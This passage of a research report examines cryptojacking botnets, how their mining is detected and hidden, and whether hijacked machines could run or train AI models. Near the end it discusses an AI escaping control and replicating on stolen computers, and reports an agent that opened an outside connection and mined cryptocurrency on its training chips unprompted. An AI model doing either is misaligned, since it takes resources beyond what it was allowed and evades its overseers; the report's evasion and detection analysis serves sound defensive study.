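| Freebuf, two wallets, 2018 | CryptoNight | 13,451 addresses | about 1.4 million | 0.3% | 7,000–35,000 |
| All known malware wallets, June 2018 | CryptoNight | unknown | 19.5 million | 4% | 98,000–488,000 |
| Retadup, one wallet, spring 2019 | CryptoNight | 850,000 | 0.4–0.9 million | 0.09% | 2,000–23,000 |
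| TeamTNT's Hildegard, January 2021 | RandomX | 220 clients | 25,050 | under 0.003% | 13–50 |
| ShadowRay 2.0, largest cluster, 2025 | RandomX | over 1,000 | 1.2–3 million | 0.02–0.05% | about 600 |
| PoeLLM, 2026 peak | RandomX | nearly 800 | 0.4–1.6 million | up to 0.02% | up to 800 |

Hash rates are comparable only between rows with the same algorithm. For example, the ShadowRay cluster's 3 million H/s represents only about a tenth as much computing as Smominru's 3.6 million H/s. The machine counts allow a rough comparison across algorithms, though a typical computer in 2026 is faster than one in 2013. Adding the rows together would probably count some wallets twice, because the June 2018 row is a total for all malware wallets.

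The ShadowRay and PoeLLM estimates assume that every machine the miners occupied was working, so they can't show whether servers gave a better yield than the Windows computers in Smominru and Retadup.

Kinsing, the hijacked routers, and the stolen and fraudulent cloud accounts are missing because they have no usable hash rate. The cloud accounts could be a large omission, since Charles Parks alone used more than $3.5 million worth of computing in eight months, much of it on graphics processors.

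### After 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 census, and the figures published since cover only single campaigns. Sysdig found about 40 XMR in TeamTNT's wallets. Elastic's *Fake Installers to Monero* describes a thief who has been hiding miners in fake software installers since late 2023. Four of the thief's wallets had received 27.88 XMR, according to public pool records. If that took two years, the thief earned about 0.04 XMR a day. Earning that much at the network's speed in October 2025 would have required around 500,000 H/s, the output of 250 to 1,000 ordinary machines.

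These amounts look tiny next to Freebuf's 163,756 XMR, partly because the Monero network now issues far fewer new coins, about 430 XMR a day in 2026 compared with about 3,800 in January 2018. A thief with the same share of the network's computing power would now earn about a ninth as many coins.

If thieves still had 4 percent of the network's hash rate in October 2026, they would be mining at about 290 million H/s. That would take 140,000 to 570,000 ordinary machines, about as many as in 2018. The ShadowRay cluster, the fastest case in the table since 2020, reached at most about 1 percent of that rate. Thieves may have a much smaller share than they used to, or researchers may be missing most of the illicit mining.

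The second possibility is hard to rule out, because wallets are harder to find when thieves run their miners through private servers or proxies, as Kinsing and TeamTNT did.

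## How the load was noticed and how miners hid it

Researchers can count the coins a thief has mined only after somebody finds the mining software. The user of a hijacked machine may complain that it is slow, an administrator may see a busy processor, a network monitor may flag traffic to a mining pool, or the pool's operator may notice thousands of machines sharing one wallet. Thieves can avoid all of these kinds of detection, but most ways of doing so reduce how much they mine. A miner that uses only a quarter of each processor needs four times as many machines to earn as much as one that uses the whole processor.

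### Why mining is easy to recognise

Most programs use the processor in bursts. A web server works when a request arrives, and a word processor spends nearly all its time waiting for someone to press a key. A miner repeats the same calculation on every core it can get for as long as it runs.

A miner also has to stay in touch with a pool. Each new block makes any work on the previous one worthless, so the pool has to send each miner a new puzzle at least 720 times a day. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the messages between miners and pools have unusual sizes. More than half of the packets in the recorded mining traffic were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10 percent in ordinary traffic.

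Mining produces very little network traffic. One recording of Monero mining has about 41 packets a minute, which at 100 bytes each comes to about 6 megabytes a day, or roughly a minute of online video. The volume rarely stands out, so a network defender has to look for the regular pattern or the destination.

According to Akamai, every Monero miner must reach one of the network's servers, directly or through a pool or proxy, and there were only about 30,000 of these servers in March 2025. Most thieves also use XMRig, which security software readily detects. *Obfuscation Overdrive* (Bill, 2025) reports that this is pushing some thieves towards other schemes. It describes malware on hijacked Docker servers that, instead of mining, keeps sending "still here" messages to a company that rewards its users with private tokens for staying connected. Outsiders can't tell whether this pays better than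 mining, because the tokens have no public record like a pool's.

### What users and administrators see

In January 2018 the security company Radiflow found a Monero miner at a European water utility. SecurityWeek's *Malware Chewed Up CPU of HMI at Wastewater Facility* reports that the miner was on a Windows XP machine operators used to monitor the plant. Radiflow's *Detection of a Crypto-Mining Malware Attack at a Water Utility* (2018) says the monitoring software had become slow to react. Two weeks before that report was published, the security writer Bruce Schneier had at first thought the miner had not affected performance, and remarked that "a smart virus doesn't kill its host" (Schneier (2018), in *Water Utility Infected by Cryptocurrency Mining Software*). Nobody at the utility seems to have suspected a miner. Slowness can have many causes, especially on a sixteen-year-old operating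 system.

Users might also notice heat, a loud fan or a battery that runs down quickly. Visitors to Coinhive's sites did complain about their fans, but there is little record of anyone finding an installed miner this way. Automatic sensors seem to do better. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) describes an earlier study that detected 99.86 percent of miners on graphics cards from measurements such as fan speed, temperature and power use. Another study put magnetic sensors next to 14 models of graphics card and caught over 98 percent of miners, with false alarms below 0.7 percent. A thief who controls the computer can't tamper with a sensor outside it, but a company would need a sensor for every machine. Tanana is sceptical of temperature readings because they also depend on the room and on how well the computer was assembled.

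Administrators can see processor use directly, and *STRIKE* lists high use on an idle machine as a common sign of cryptojacking. They may also see the cost on a cloud bill. However, neither sign seems to have alerted Tesla when thieves mined on its Amazon account.

The security startup RedLock came across that miner in January 2018 while trying to work out who had left the keys to an Amazon account on a control page with no password. Hackett (2018), in *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency*, reports that Tesla fixed the problem in about two business days once RedLock told it. In a post quoted by SecurityBrief Asia, RedLock said that processor use on Tesla's dashboard was "not very high", and it inferred that the thieves had deliberately kept it low. However, a few miners running at full speed on a large, mostly idle system would have looked much the same.

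*CryptoGuard* says the thieves made more than $3 million. RedLock, which found the miner, didn't know how long they had been there or how much they had mined, so that figure may come from a different case.

### What networks and pools see

Radiflow connected its network monitor to the water utility's system on 21 January 2018. The first alert came at 18:48 that day, for an unusual connection to an outside address that turned out to be a Monero pool. About 40 percent of the traffic the monitor recorded was mining. Since mining sends so little data, the network must have been very quiet, or the miner must have been on a lot of servers. A new destination is easy to spot on a quiet network, but the same address would attract much less attention on a university network, where new connections are made all the time.

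A pool can see how many machines are using each wallet. *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) describes a pool rule that blocks a wallet for an hour if it has more than 1,000 miners. Smominru's estimated 37,000 working machines would have far exceeded that limit if they had connected directly. Thieves can get around the limit by connecting the machines through a proxy, but they then depend on that proxy.

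Akamai's researchers got one operation's main proxy banned from its mining pool by sending the pool bad results through the proxy. The operation had been active for six years, and the pool had evidently not acted on its own. Dahan says the ban cut the thieves' income from almost $50,000 a year to $12,000.

### Three automatic detectors

*CryptoGuard* presents a detector of the same name for Linux cloud machines. It monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or briefly give up the processor. The first stage looks for suspicious machines, and the second looks for the program responsible. CryptoCatch examines encrypted network traffic, and Tanana's detector examines the load and memory use of a graphics card.

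| Detector | Test | Miners caught | False alarms | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CryptoGuard*, first stage | recordings of virtual machines, with 123 malware samples | 95% | 2.4% of clean recordings | 0.06 percentage points of processor use on a quiet machine |
| Shi and colleagues | 28,074 connections on a campus network, 150 of them mining | 88% | 3.85%, or none after a second check | under 60% of one desktop processor at 4,000 connections a second |
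| Tanana | 10 mining configurations and 5 legitimate programs | 8 of 10 | 1 of 5 | not reported |

The first row shows the better of two versions of CryptoGuard. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, a company with 10,000 clean machines would get about 240 false alarms each time it checked them all. The second stage is meant to dismiss these, and its better version wrongly flagged about 1.3 percent of ordinary programs.

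CryptoGuard's main advantage is in detecting throttled miners. The researchers compared it with a detector that relies on processor use, scoring both on a measure that combines the share of miners caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Both scored about 98 percent when the miner used at least half the processor. When the miner used a quarter or less, CryptoGuard still scored about 98 percent, while the other detector fell to 33 percent.

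The results may overstate CryptoGuard's performance, though. The researchers trained its first stage on the first 168 seconds of each five-minute recording and tested it on the last 90, so it was recognising miners it had already seen. Of the 123 samples, 100 came from one malware family, Sysrv. The overhead also looks less negligible on busy machines. Web servers and databases under heavy load used an average of 11 percent more processor time with CryptoGuard running. If those machines were already at full capacity, their owner would need about one extra server for every nine.

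On a campus network, CryptoCatch had to find 150 mining connections among almost 28,000 others. Its sensitive setting flagged 132 of them but also raised about 1,075 false alarms, or eight for every mining connection it correctly flagged. CryptoCatch then contacted each suspected address as a miner would and kept the alarm only if the reply looked like a mining pool's. This removed every false alarm and kept all 132 correct ones. The detection rate of 88 percent was still well below the 99 percent in laboratory tests. Shi and colleagues expect detection to be harder when miners use a virtual private network or when pools reply only to known members.

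Tanana found that miners kept the graphics card steadily busy and nearly filled its memory, while games and design software varied more. Tanana's detector caught eight of ten miners, missing two that kept changing their load, and wrongly flagged a program for testing computer speed. With so few samples, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 97 percent. The samples were ordinary mining programs with settings taken from security websites, so Tanana has yet to try the detector on live malware.

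### Would they catch other work?

A thief running something other than a miner would partly or entirely evade these detectors. CryptoCatch's second check relies on mining pools responding to new members in a standard way. Without an equivalent for the new job, CryptoCatch would still raise eight false alarms for every correct one. Its first check would also have to be trained on a new traffic pattern, and a program that rarely contacted other machines would produce little traffic to train on.

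CryptoGuard would probably adapt best. After retraining with samples of Mirai, malware that does not mine, its better version recognised Mirai about as reliably as it did the miners. But retraining requires samples, so the first thief to run a new kind of program would have an advantage until a defender captured a copy.

AI training would probably show Tanana's signs of mining too, since it can also keep a graphics card busy and fill its memory. Those signs would still be suspicious on an office computer that nobody uses for AI, but they would be normal on an AI company's servers. Tanana isn't sure the detector could pick out a miner running alongside AI training.

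Simpler signs carry over better to workloads other than mining. A computer that is busy at three in the morning is worth checking, whatever it is calculating. Radiflow's monitor flagged the water utility's miner because its traffic was going to an unusual destination, before anyone knew that the destination was a mining pool.

### What hiding costs

Some miners run only while the user is away. Microsoft (2026) describes malware spread through fake download pages for hardware-monitoring tools and similar programs, which appeal to people with powerful graphics cards. The malware stops mining when the owner is using the computer or another program is using the graphics card heavily.

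If a miner runs only when the owner isn't using the computer, the mining time lost depends on the owner's habits. An office computer that is on all day and night and used for eight hours can still mine for sixteen. A gaming computer that is on for five hours a day and used for four can mine for only one, so it takes 24 of them to match one machine mining around the clock.

Throttling, or holding the miner below full load, has a more predictable drawback. A thief who wants 1 million H/s from machines that can each do 1,000 H/s needs 1,000 machines at full load, but 4,000 at 25 percent. Any of the 3,000 extra machines the thief has to break into could be a researcher's decoy.

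Throttling can make up for slower mining if it makes infections last longer. A machine that mines at 25 percent load for 40 days earns as much as one at full load for 10. But thieves also lose machines for reasons unrelated to the load, such as a rival gang taking over the machine or the owner installing a new operating system.

For example, suppose that a thief running at full load loses 10 percent of the machines each day, half of them because somebody notices the load. The average infection lasts 10 days. If throttling to 25 percent kept anyone from noticing, the thief would lose 5 percent a day and the average infection would last 20 days. Each machine would then earn half as much as it did at full load. Throttling to 25 percent would break even if the load caused three-quarters of the losses and throttling prevented all of those.

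| Share of processor used | Machines needed to match 1,000 at full load | Days needed to match 10 at full load | Share of losses the load must cause for throttling to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,430 | 14 | 30% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 25% | 4,000 | 40 | 75% |
| 12.5% | 8,000 | 80 | 87.5% |

This may be why many thieves set only mild limits on the miner's processor use. Most of TeamTNT's scripts allowed the miner 70 percent of the processor, and the Ollama miner that Akamai described used up to half. Heavy throttling makes least sense for a worm like Smominru, which lost machines to rival gangs and could replace them automatically.

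Hiding the miner from the list of running programs does not slow mining, but it usually requires full administrator rights. SANS Internet Storm Center's *From Perfctl to InfoStealer* describes a test in which perfctl, a well-hidden Linux miner, was run without those rights. The miner still ran, but it was visible in that list.

### A quiet miner and a loud one

Aqua Security's *perfctl* (2024) reports that the perfctl malware had been attacking Linux servers for three or four years. Aqua thought it had targeted millions of them and perhaps infected thousands. The miner uses as much of the processor as it can while the server is idle, then stops when somebody logs in. It also replaces some system tools with versions that leave it out of their reports.

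If an administrator logs in to a server for an hour a day, pausing the miner during that hour reduces its output by about 4 percent, compared with 75 percent from throttling it to a quarter of the processor. Pausing also makes the problem hard to investigate, because the load disappears as soon as the administrator connects to look for it. A monitoring system that records processor use continuously would still show the busy periods.

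Many owners noticed perfctl despite its hiding techniques. When it attacked one of Aqua's decoys, the researchers found no published analysis of it, but they found complaints on forums in Spanish, Russian, Korean and several other languages. Aqua's chief researcher, Assaf Morag, told Dark Reading that such posts went back three or four years and that people were trying and failing to kill the malware. The hiding techniques seem to have protected it from removal better than from discovery. Aqua gives no hash rate or earnings, so there is no way to tell how much money it made.

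Trellix's *Technical Deep Dive*, published in February 2026, describes the opposite approach, in which thieves put a miner in pirated office software and ran it as fast as possible. Trellix says this often made the computer unstable. The malware changed processor settings in a way that can raise the RandomX hash rate by 15 to 50 percent. If the miner kept failing to start, the malware could shut down the Windows desktop, making the taskbar and icons vanish. When the owner closed or deleted one part of the malware, other parts restarted it, so it was hard to remove even though it was easy to notice.

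The thieves had set the malware to delete itself after 23 December 2025, so they apparently didn't need infections to last. But the campaign was too small to show whether running at full speed is profitable. On 8 December the pool listed one active machine averaging about 1,240 H/s, the speed of an ordinary computer. At the network's speed that October, it would have needed about 28 years to earn one XMR. Trellix thought the thieves were still testing.

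### How long infections last

Reports often give the age of a whole campaign, which can be far longer than a miner runs on any one machine. *CryptoGuard*, for instance, says that WatchDog operated undetected for two years. WatchDog's operators could have done that with infections that lasted a week each, as long as they kept finding new servers.

| Case | Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
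| Smominru, 2019 | 10–15 days | average infection, estimated from host counts |
| MikroTik routers, 2018–2019 | half gone within 18 days, 30% lasted over 50 | infections followed through repeated scans |
| PoeLLM, 2026 | probably under six weeks | typical infection, estimated from host counts |
| Charles Parks, 2021 | about seven weeks | average account at one provider |
| OpenWebUI servers | over a year for some | longest infections found |
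| WatchDog | two years | age of the campaign |
| perfctl | three to four years | age of the campaign |
| Operation described by Dahan | six years | age of the campaign |

In the best measurements, single infections lasted weeks. The table includes only miners that someone found, and undetected miners may last much longer.

A one-off search has the opposite bias, because it is more likely to catch long infections than short ones. Suppose thieves infect ten servers a day, and nine of the infections last 10 days while the tenth lasts 300. On any given day, 90 short infections and 300 long ones are running, so a researcher who scans for them will find that 77 percent are long, although only 10 percent of new infections are. The OpenWebUI cases may overstate the share of long infections in the same way. Bijmans avoided most of this problem by scanning for hijacked routers twice a week for ten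 months.

Surveys that don't rely on complaints can give some idea of what owners miss. RedLock estimated in 2018 that 8 percent of organisations using public cloud services had had cryptojacking incidents, though it sold security services. Monero's total hash rate also sets an upper limit on undiscovered Monero mining. In October 2026 it was equivalent to between 3.6 million and 14 million ordinary machines at full load, and legitimate miners must account for part of that. There is no comparable limit for other kinds of stolen computing.

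### Good hiding, or nobody looking

Many of the long infections were on machines that hardly anyone was checking. The OpenWebUI servers were open to anyone on the internet, and most of Retadup's victims had only the antivirus that came with Windows. The water utility's miner triggered an alert within hours of Radiflow connecting its monitor, so it had probably gone unnoticed only because there had been no monitor before. The thieves at Tesla may have been hiding, but they had got in through a control page without a password, which also suggests that nobody was paying much attention.

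The evidence that miners hid well comes mainly from perfctl. Even with perfctl, many owners knew that something was wrong but lacked the skill or tools to remove the malware. Failed removal is itself a common reason for long infections. For example, a quarter of Smominru's victims were reinfected after cleaning their machines.

Most of the long infections on record therefore look more like neglect than skilful concealment. The record is weak evidence about the best-hidden miners, because a miner that escaped a careful defender would not be on it. A fairer test would install a new detector on many well-run networks and count the miners that the existing defences had missed. None of the three detector studies did this. CryptoGuard and Tanana's program ran on test machines, and Shi and colleagues already knew the address of every mining pool in their campus test.

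## What mining shows about running AI and other heavy work on hijacked machines

Mining is about the easiest heavy workload to run on hijacked machines. It splits into independent attempts and needs little memory or network traffic. It also loses almost nothing when a host drops out, because the next attempt has the same chance of success on any machine, however many have already failed.

Smominru's operators had all these advantages and still used only about 3 to 17 percent of their hosts' capacity. A thief with a more demanding job should expect to get even less computing power from the same machines.

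### Five workloads compared

| Workload | How it splits | Memory | Network traffic | If a host vanishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining Monero | independent attempts | about 2 GB | about 6 MB a day | almost nothing lost | a pool, for any amount of work |
| Password cracking | independent guesses, in ranges that somebody hands out | usually little | very little | another host repeats its range | nobody, until a guess succeeds |
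| Inference, small model | one request per machine | about 5 GB | a 4 GB download, then a few kilobytes per request | one answer lost | customers the thief has to find |
| Inference, model too large for one machine | dozens of machines work on each answer in turn | over 300 GB in total | small messages, with a delay at every step | every answer in that chain stops | customers the thief has to find |
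| Training | machines keep combining their results | several times the size of the model, or of a machine's part of it | gigabytes, again and again | the others wait or go on without it | nobody, until the model is useful |

Password cracking is the work most like mining. The thief has a stolen list of hashed passwords and tries one guess after another until a hash matches. But the thief earns nothing from failed guesses, and has to keep track of which ones the hosts have finished, because a host that disappears halfway through its share of the guesses may leave the right one untried.

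Inference with a small model also splits well across machines. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about 4 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on many desktops, and each machine can answer requests alone. The thief has to send those 4 gigabytes to every new host, as much data as a miner exchanges in almost two years. The processor reads the whole model from memory to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), so an older computer that reads 20 gigabytes a second can produce at most five tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads.

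A large model is much harder to run. One with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, needs about 336 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. If every host had 8 gigabytes to spare, the thief would need a chain of 42 hosts, each holding a slice of the model and passing its result to the next. The messages are small, but with a delay of 50 milliseconds per step, each token takes about two seconds and a 500-token answer takes over 17 minutes. The chain can work on many answers at once, so its total output could still be substantial. However, if infections last 10 days on average, the chain will lose one of its 42 hosts about every six hours, not counting computers whose owners switch them off at night.

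Training is the hardest of the five. Each chip works through a batch of data, finds a small improvement to the model, and shares it with all the others before going on. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers home computers training a 671-billion-parameter model in the simplest way, with each sending every update in full. It calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one update would take 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

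Losing hosts is another problem. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that standard training software stalls when a machine drops out during an exchange, and then stops the whole job. Even Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips in its own data centres. If Smominru had 37,000 working hosts and each lasted 10 to 15 days, as hosts did in 2019, it would have lost one every 23 to 35 seconds.

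### Smominru in H100s

An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. One H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI. To convert a botnet's hash rate into H100 equivalents, we need to know how much arithmetic a processor can do for each unit of hash rate.

The hash rates in the RandomX documentation make this possible. A processor's peak arithmetic speed is its number of cores multiplied by its clock speed and by the number of operations each core can do per clock cycle. The table uses the manufacturers' base clock speeds and 32-bit precision, since these processors gain nothing from 16-bit arithmetic.

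| Processor | Peak speed (billion operations per second) | Per H/s of CryptoNight | Per H/s of RandomX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i9-9900K | 922 | 1.4 billion | 0.16 billion |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1700 | 384 | 0.7 billion | 0.09 billion |
| Intel Core i7-8550U | 230 | 1.2 billion | 0.14 billion |
| Intel Core i3-3220 | 106 | 2.5 billion | 0.21 billion |

Smominru ran at about 3.6 million H/s under CryptoNight in January 2018. Multiplying by 0.7 to 2.5 billion gives 2.7 to 9 quadrillion operations per second, or about 3 to 9 H100s. Data-centre servers often hold eight H100s, so the working part of a botnet of half a million computers was worth roughly one server. (If all 526,000 hosts had mined at 125 H/s, the answer would be 50 to 170 H100s.)

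We can check this with the small model described above. At five tokens a second each, 37,000 hosts would produce 185,000 tokens a second. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so an H100 could produce at most 62,000 tokens a second, and perhaps a quarter of that in practice. Smominru would therefore have matched the output of 3 to 12 H100s. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every host had enough free memory for the model, which many old office machines and small servers would not have had.

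The same conversion works for other cases:

| Case | Hash rate (H/s) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smominru, January 2018 | 3.6 million, CryptoNight | 3–9 |
| All known malware wallets, June 2018 | 19.5 million, CryptoNight | 15–50 |
| ShadowRay 2.0, largest cluster, 2025 | 1.2–3 million, RandomX | 0.1–0.6 |
| PoeLLM, 2026 peak | 0.4–1.6 million, RandomX | 0.04–0.3 |
| Whole Monero network, October 2026 | 7.17 billion, RandomX | 700–1,500 |

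The last row includes every legitimate miner and specialised machines that can't run AI. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the world had AI chips equal to 15.7 million H100s. All Monero miners together, legitimate or not, therefore have about 0.01% of that computing power.

### A few thousand servers with graphics chips

Suppose instead that a thief hijacks 3,000 servers, each with one modern graphics chip. The full capacity in the table below comes from Nvidia's rated speeds for 16-bit arithmetic. The last column shows the thief's assumed share, 10 to 60 percent of that capacity. Ten percent is near the middle of Smominru's range, and 60 percent is the share of machines that miners occupied on ShadowRay's largest cluster.

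| Chip in each server | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Full capacity in H100s | What the thief gets, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 (an older, low-power data-centre chip) | 65 | 200 | 20–120 |
| RTX 4090 (a top gaming card from 2022) | 165 | 500 | 50–300 |
| A100 (the H100's predecessor) | 312 | 950 | 95–570 |

Even the worst result here is better than Smominru's. One RTX 4090 does arithmetic about 1,300 times as fast as an average working Smominru host, so the kind of machine matters far more than the number.

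The example is hypothetical, though. Most of PoeLLM's servers were running programs that don't need a graphics chip, and fewer than 800 were active at once. Charles Parks got closer by renting computing power without paying for it. At an assumed $3 an hour per A100, the unpaid $3.5 million would have kept about 200 A100s busy for eight months, which is equal to roughly 60 H100s. Parks probably rented weaker chips for much of that time, so this is only a guide to the scale.

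### What the conversion leaves out

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because processors often run faster than their base clock speed and real programs rarely reach peak performance. The choice of measure can change the figures even more.

If both sides were compared at 32-bit arithmetic, Smominru would match 40 to 130 H100s, because an H100 is about fifteen times slower at that precision. That comparison would suit some scientific work, but AI models seldom need 32-bit precision. Comparing memory speed gives a still higher figure. At 20 gigabytes a second each, 37,000 hosts could read 740 terabytes a second, as much as 220 H100s. This would be a fair measure if each H100 answered one person at a time, but a busy H100 works on many answers each time it reads the model, and old processors are too slow to gain much from doing the same.

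The conversion can also be too low, because it is based on mining with ordinary processors and leaves out any graphics cards the victims owned.

Most importantly, adding up the machines assumes they could work together. A server with eight H100s can hold a large model and pass data between its chips at hundreds of gigabytes a second. Smominru's hosts had no such connection, so they could have matched the server only on work that splits into small, independent pieces.

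### Folding@home

Volunteer projects have drawn far more computing power from scattered computers than any known thief has. Folding@home runs simulations of how proteins move on computers whose owners have installed its software. When it turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening*, estimate that it peaked at 1.01 quintillion operations per second, five times the peak speed of the fastest traditional supercomputer at the time.

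That is about 1,000 H100s by the measure used for Smominru, or between 110 and 380 Smominrus. The estimate is deliberately low because the researchers counted the devices that took part over three days and assumed that each was slower than hardware released before 2015. Epoch AI uses a higher figure, 2.43 quintillion.

About 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores were running simulations at the peak. Even if each core had been as fast as a core in the old i3-3220 in the table above, the cores would have supplied only a quarter of the total computing power, so most of it probably came from the graphics chips. The volunteers also wanted the program to run, so they had no reason to remove it and it didn't have to hide from them, and it had no rival gangs to compete with.

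Folding@home also chose its work to suit scattered machines. Researchers had spent years finding ways to divide long simulations into "work units" that don't depend on one another. A computer contacts the project's servers when it starts a unit and again when it finishes, tens of minutes to a few days later. This arrangement would suit a botnet fairly well if the units were short. If infections last 10 days on average, about 18 percent of two-day units would never be returned, compared with about 0.1 percent of 20-minute units.

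### Training models over the internet

Training is harder to divide among machines, but several groups have now trained language models on machines that communicate over ordinary internet connections. An early volunteer project, described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), took 22 days on consumer hardware to finish a run that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100 chips. Each volunteer's machine held a full copy of the model, which limited the model's size.

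Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is far larger, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each participant trained alone for 20 minutes, then sent the others a summary of the changes to the model, compressed to less than 1/146 of its full size. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

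These participants were very different from Smominru's hosts. Each was expected to have at least eight B200s, data-centre chips that are more than twice as fast as an H100. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, which implies at least 135 B200s, equivalent to about 300 H100s. They joined openly and earned rewards through a blockchain.

Pluralis-8B, trained from 14 May to 23 June 2026, is the better test of small machines. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold, and machines with the same stage occasionally averaged 5 percent of their parameters in the background, so no machine had to wait. Altogether, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at any one time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over the 40 days, including repeat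 visits, and the training kept going.

The whole system processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Avraham and colleagues report that it got 63 percent as much training out of each unit of computing power as a data centre with H100s would. By their figures, the pooled machines had the arithmetic speed of about 41 H100s but trained only as fast as about 26 H100s in a data centre.

Few hijacked machines could have joined the run. A contributor needed a graphics chip with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The typical machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, which suggests that many were professional or rented machines rather than home computers. Pluralis, the company behind the run, also kept 44 of its own machines in use throughout, and only those handled the first and last stages.

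| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Smominru, January 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines at one time | about 17, with at least eight B200s each | about 60 contributors' and 44 of the company's own | about 37,000 working |
| Typical hardware | data-centre servers | high-end graphics cards | small servers and older PCs |
| H100 equivalents | about 300 | about 41 | 3–9 |
| Owners' attitude | rewarded for taking part | volunteered | would remove it if they noticed |

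Checking the work would also be harder for a thief than for a mining pool. Covenant-72B needed a separate system to test whether a participant's changes improved the model, and that system didn't test every participant in every round. Thousands of hijacked hosts would probably include some decoys run by researchers, who could return bad results on purpose, as Akamai did to get a mining proxy banned. If each host held the whole model, the researchers could also copy it.

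Reinforcement learning includes a step that is closer to mining than the rest of training is. A model attempts many practice problems, then learns from the attempts that scored best. The attempts are independent, and some can come from a slightly outdated version of the model with little harm. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models this way, used more than 800 machines in 2025 to generate attempts for a model called INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI says those machines used four times as much computing as the ones that did the learning. A botnet with good graphics chips could plausibly generate the attempts while the thief kept the learning on a few reliable machines.

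AI training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, but at the end of 2025 the largest runs still used only about a thousandth as much computing as the largest data-centre runs. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at full scale but doubts that anyone will gather enough machines this decade. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that this kind of training matters to governments because many proposals for regulating AI rely on large data centres being easy to find. But the participants in these runs are scattered, not hidden, and Pluralis showed the locations of its contributors' machines on a public web page.

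### Could an AI support itself on stolen machines?

Some researchers worry that an AI system could escape its developers' control, copy itself to other computers and buy or steal more computing power. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed this scenario in 2024 and called it "rogue replication".

The forum post *Algorithmic perfection* imagines a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters spreading over the internet like ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000. At four bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would take up 3.5 gigabytes of memory and fit on many hijacked PCs. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 35 gigabytes, more than most of them have.

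The main reason for doubt, which the post also gives, is that a model this small may not be capable enough. The post cites METR's view that rogue replication requires an AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 40 hours or more. If only very large models can do that, the AI would need machines with enough memory to hold one. Some people debating this online have pointed out that the strongest models probably don't fit even on a server with eight H100s.

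They disagree more about whether anyone could cut off an AI's supply of computing. One side thinks it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, but fairly easy to stop it from spending that money on computing. The other side replies that this would mean controlling everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s, which could be very difficult. This side also notes that an AI project run by people needs employees, who are easier to trace and stop than software.

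The mining record gives some support to both. Parks got past the providers' customer checks for eight months in 2021, but the providers kept closing the accounts. An AI that had to move its whole operation every seven weeks, as Parks did on average, would be under constant pressure, though it might move faster than Parks did.

Hijacking machines looks like the weaker way to run a large model. A chain of 42 old PCs would break several times a day and produce one token every two seconds. At that speed, a task that required writing 100,000 tokens would take more than two days of uninterrupted work. Stealing access to a model that someone else is already running (see the section on AI servers) avoids that problem, but the thief can't control which model is running or how long the access lasts.

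### An agent that mined on its training hardware

At least one AI system has mined cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to. It happened while a team at the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, a model designed as an agent that carries out tasks by using software tools and running code. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes the incident in a section on safety.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptomining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations came back at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alerts with its training records and found that their times matched particular practice tasks in which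 the agent was using tools and running code. The records showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

In one case, the agent opened a connection that could have let someone outside control the server. The team also found that it had used some of the graphics chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them. The team describes both as side effects of reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for results and can lead it to try actions that nobody intended.

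*Let It Flow* doesn't say which currency the agent mined, how long it mined, how many chips it used or whose wallet would have received the coins. Without a wallet or a hash rate, outsiders can't estimate how much computing the mining used. The amount was probably small, since the team learned of the mining from the firewall and not from slower training. The paper also doesn't reproduce the agent's logs, so outsiders can't judge whether the agent was pursuing money or had copied something from its training data.

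The team found out through unusual network traffic, as in other mining cases, including the one at the European water utility. A heavy load would not have looked strange, because the agent was already running on powerful chips that were supposed to be busy. If the agent had used the chips for inference and sent nothing outside, the firewall would not have flagged anything.

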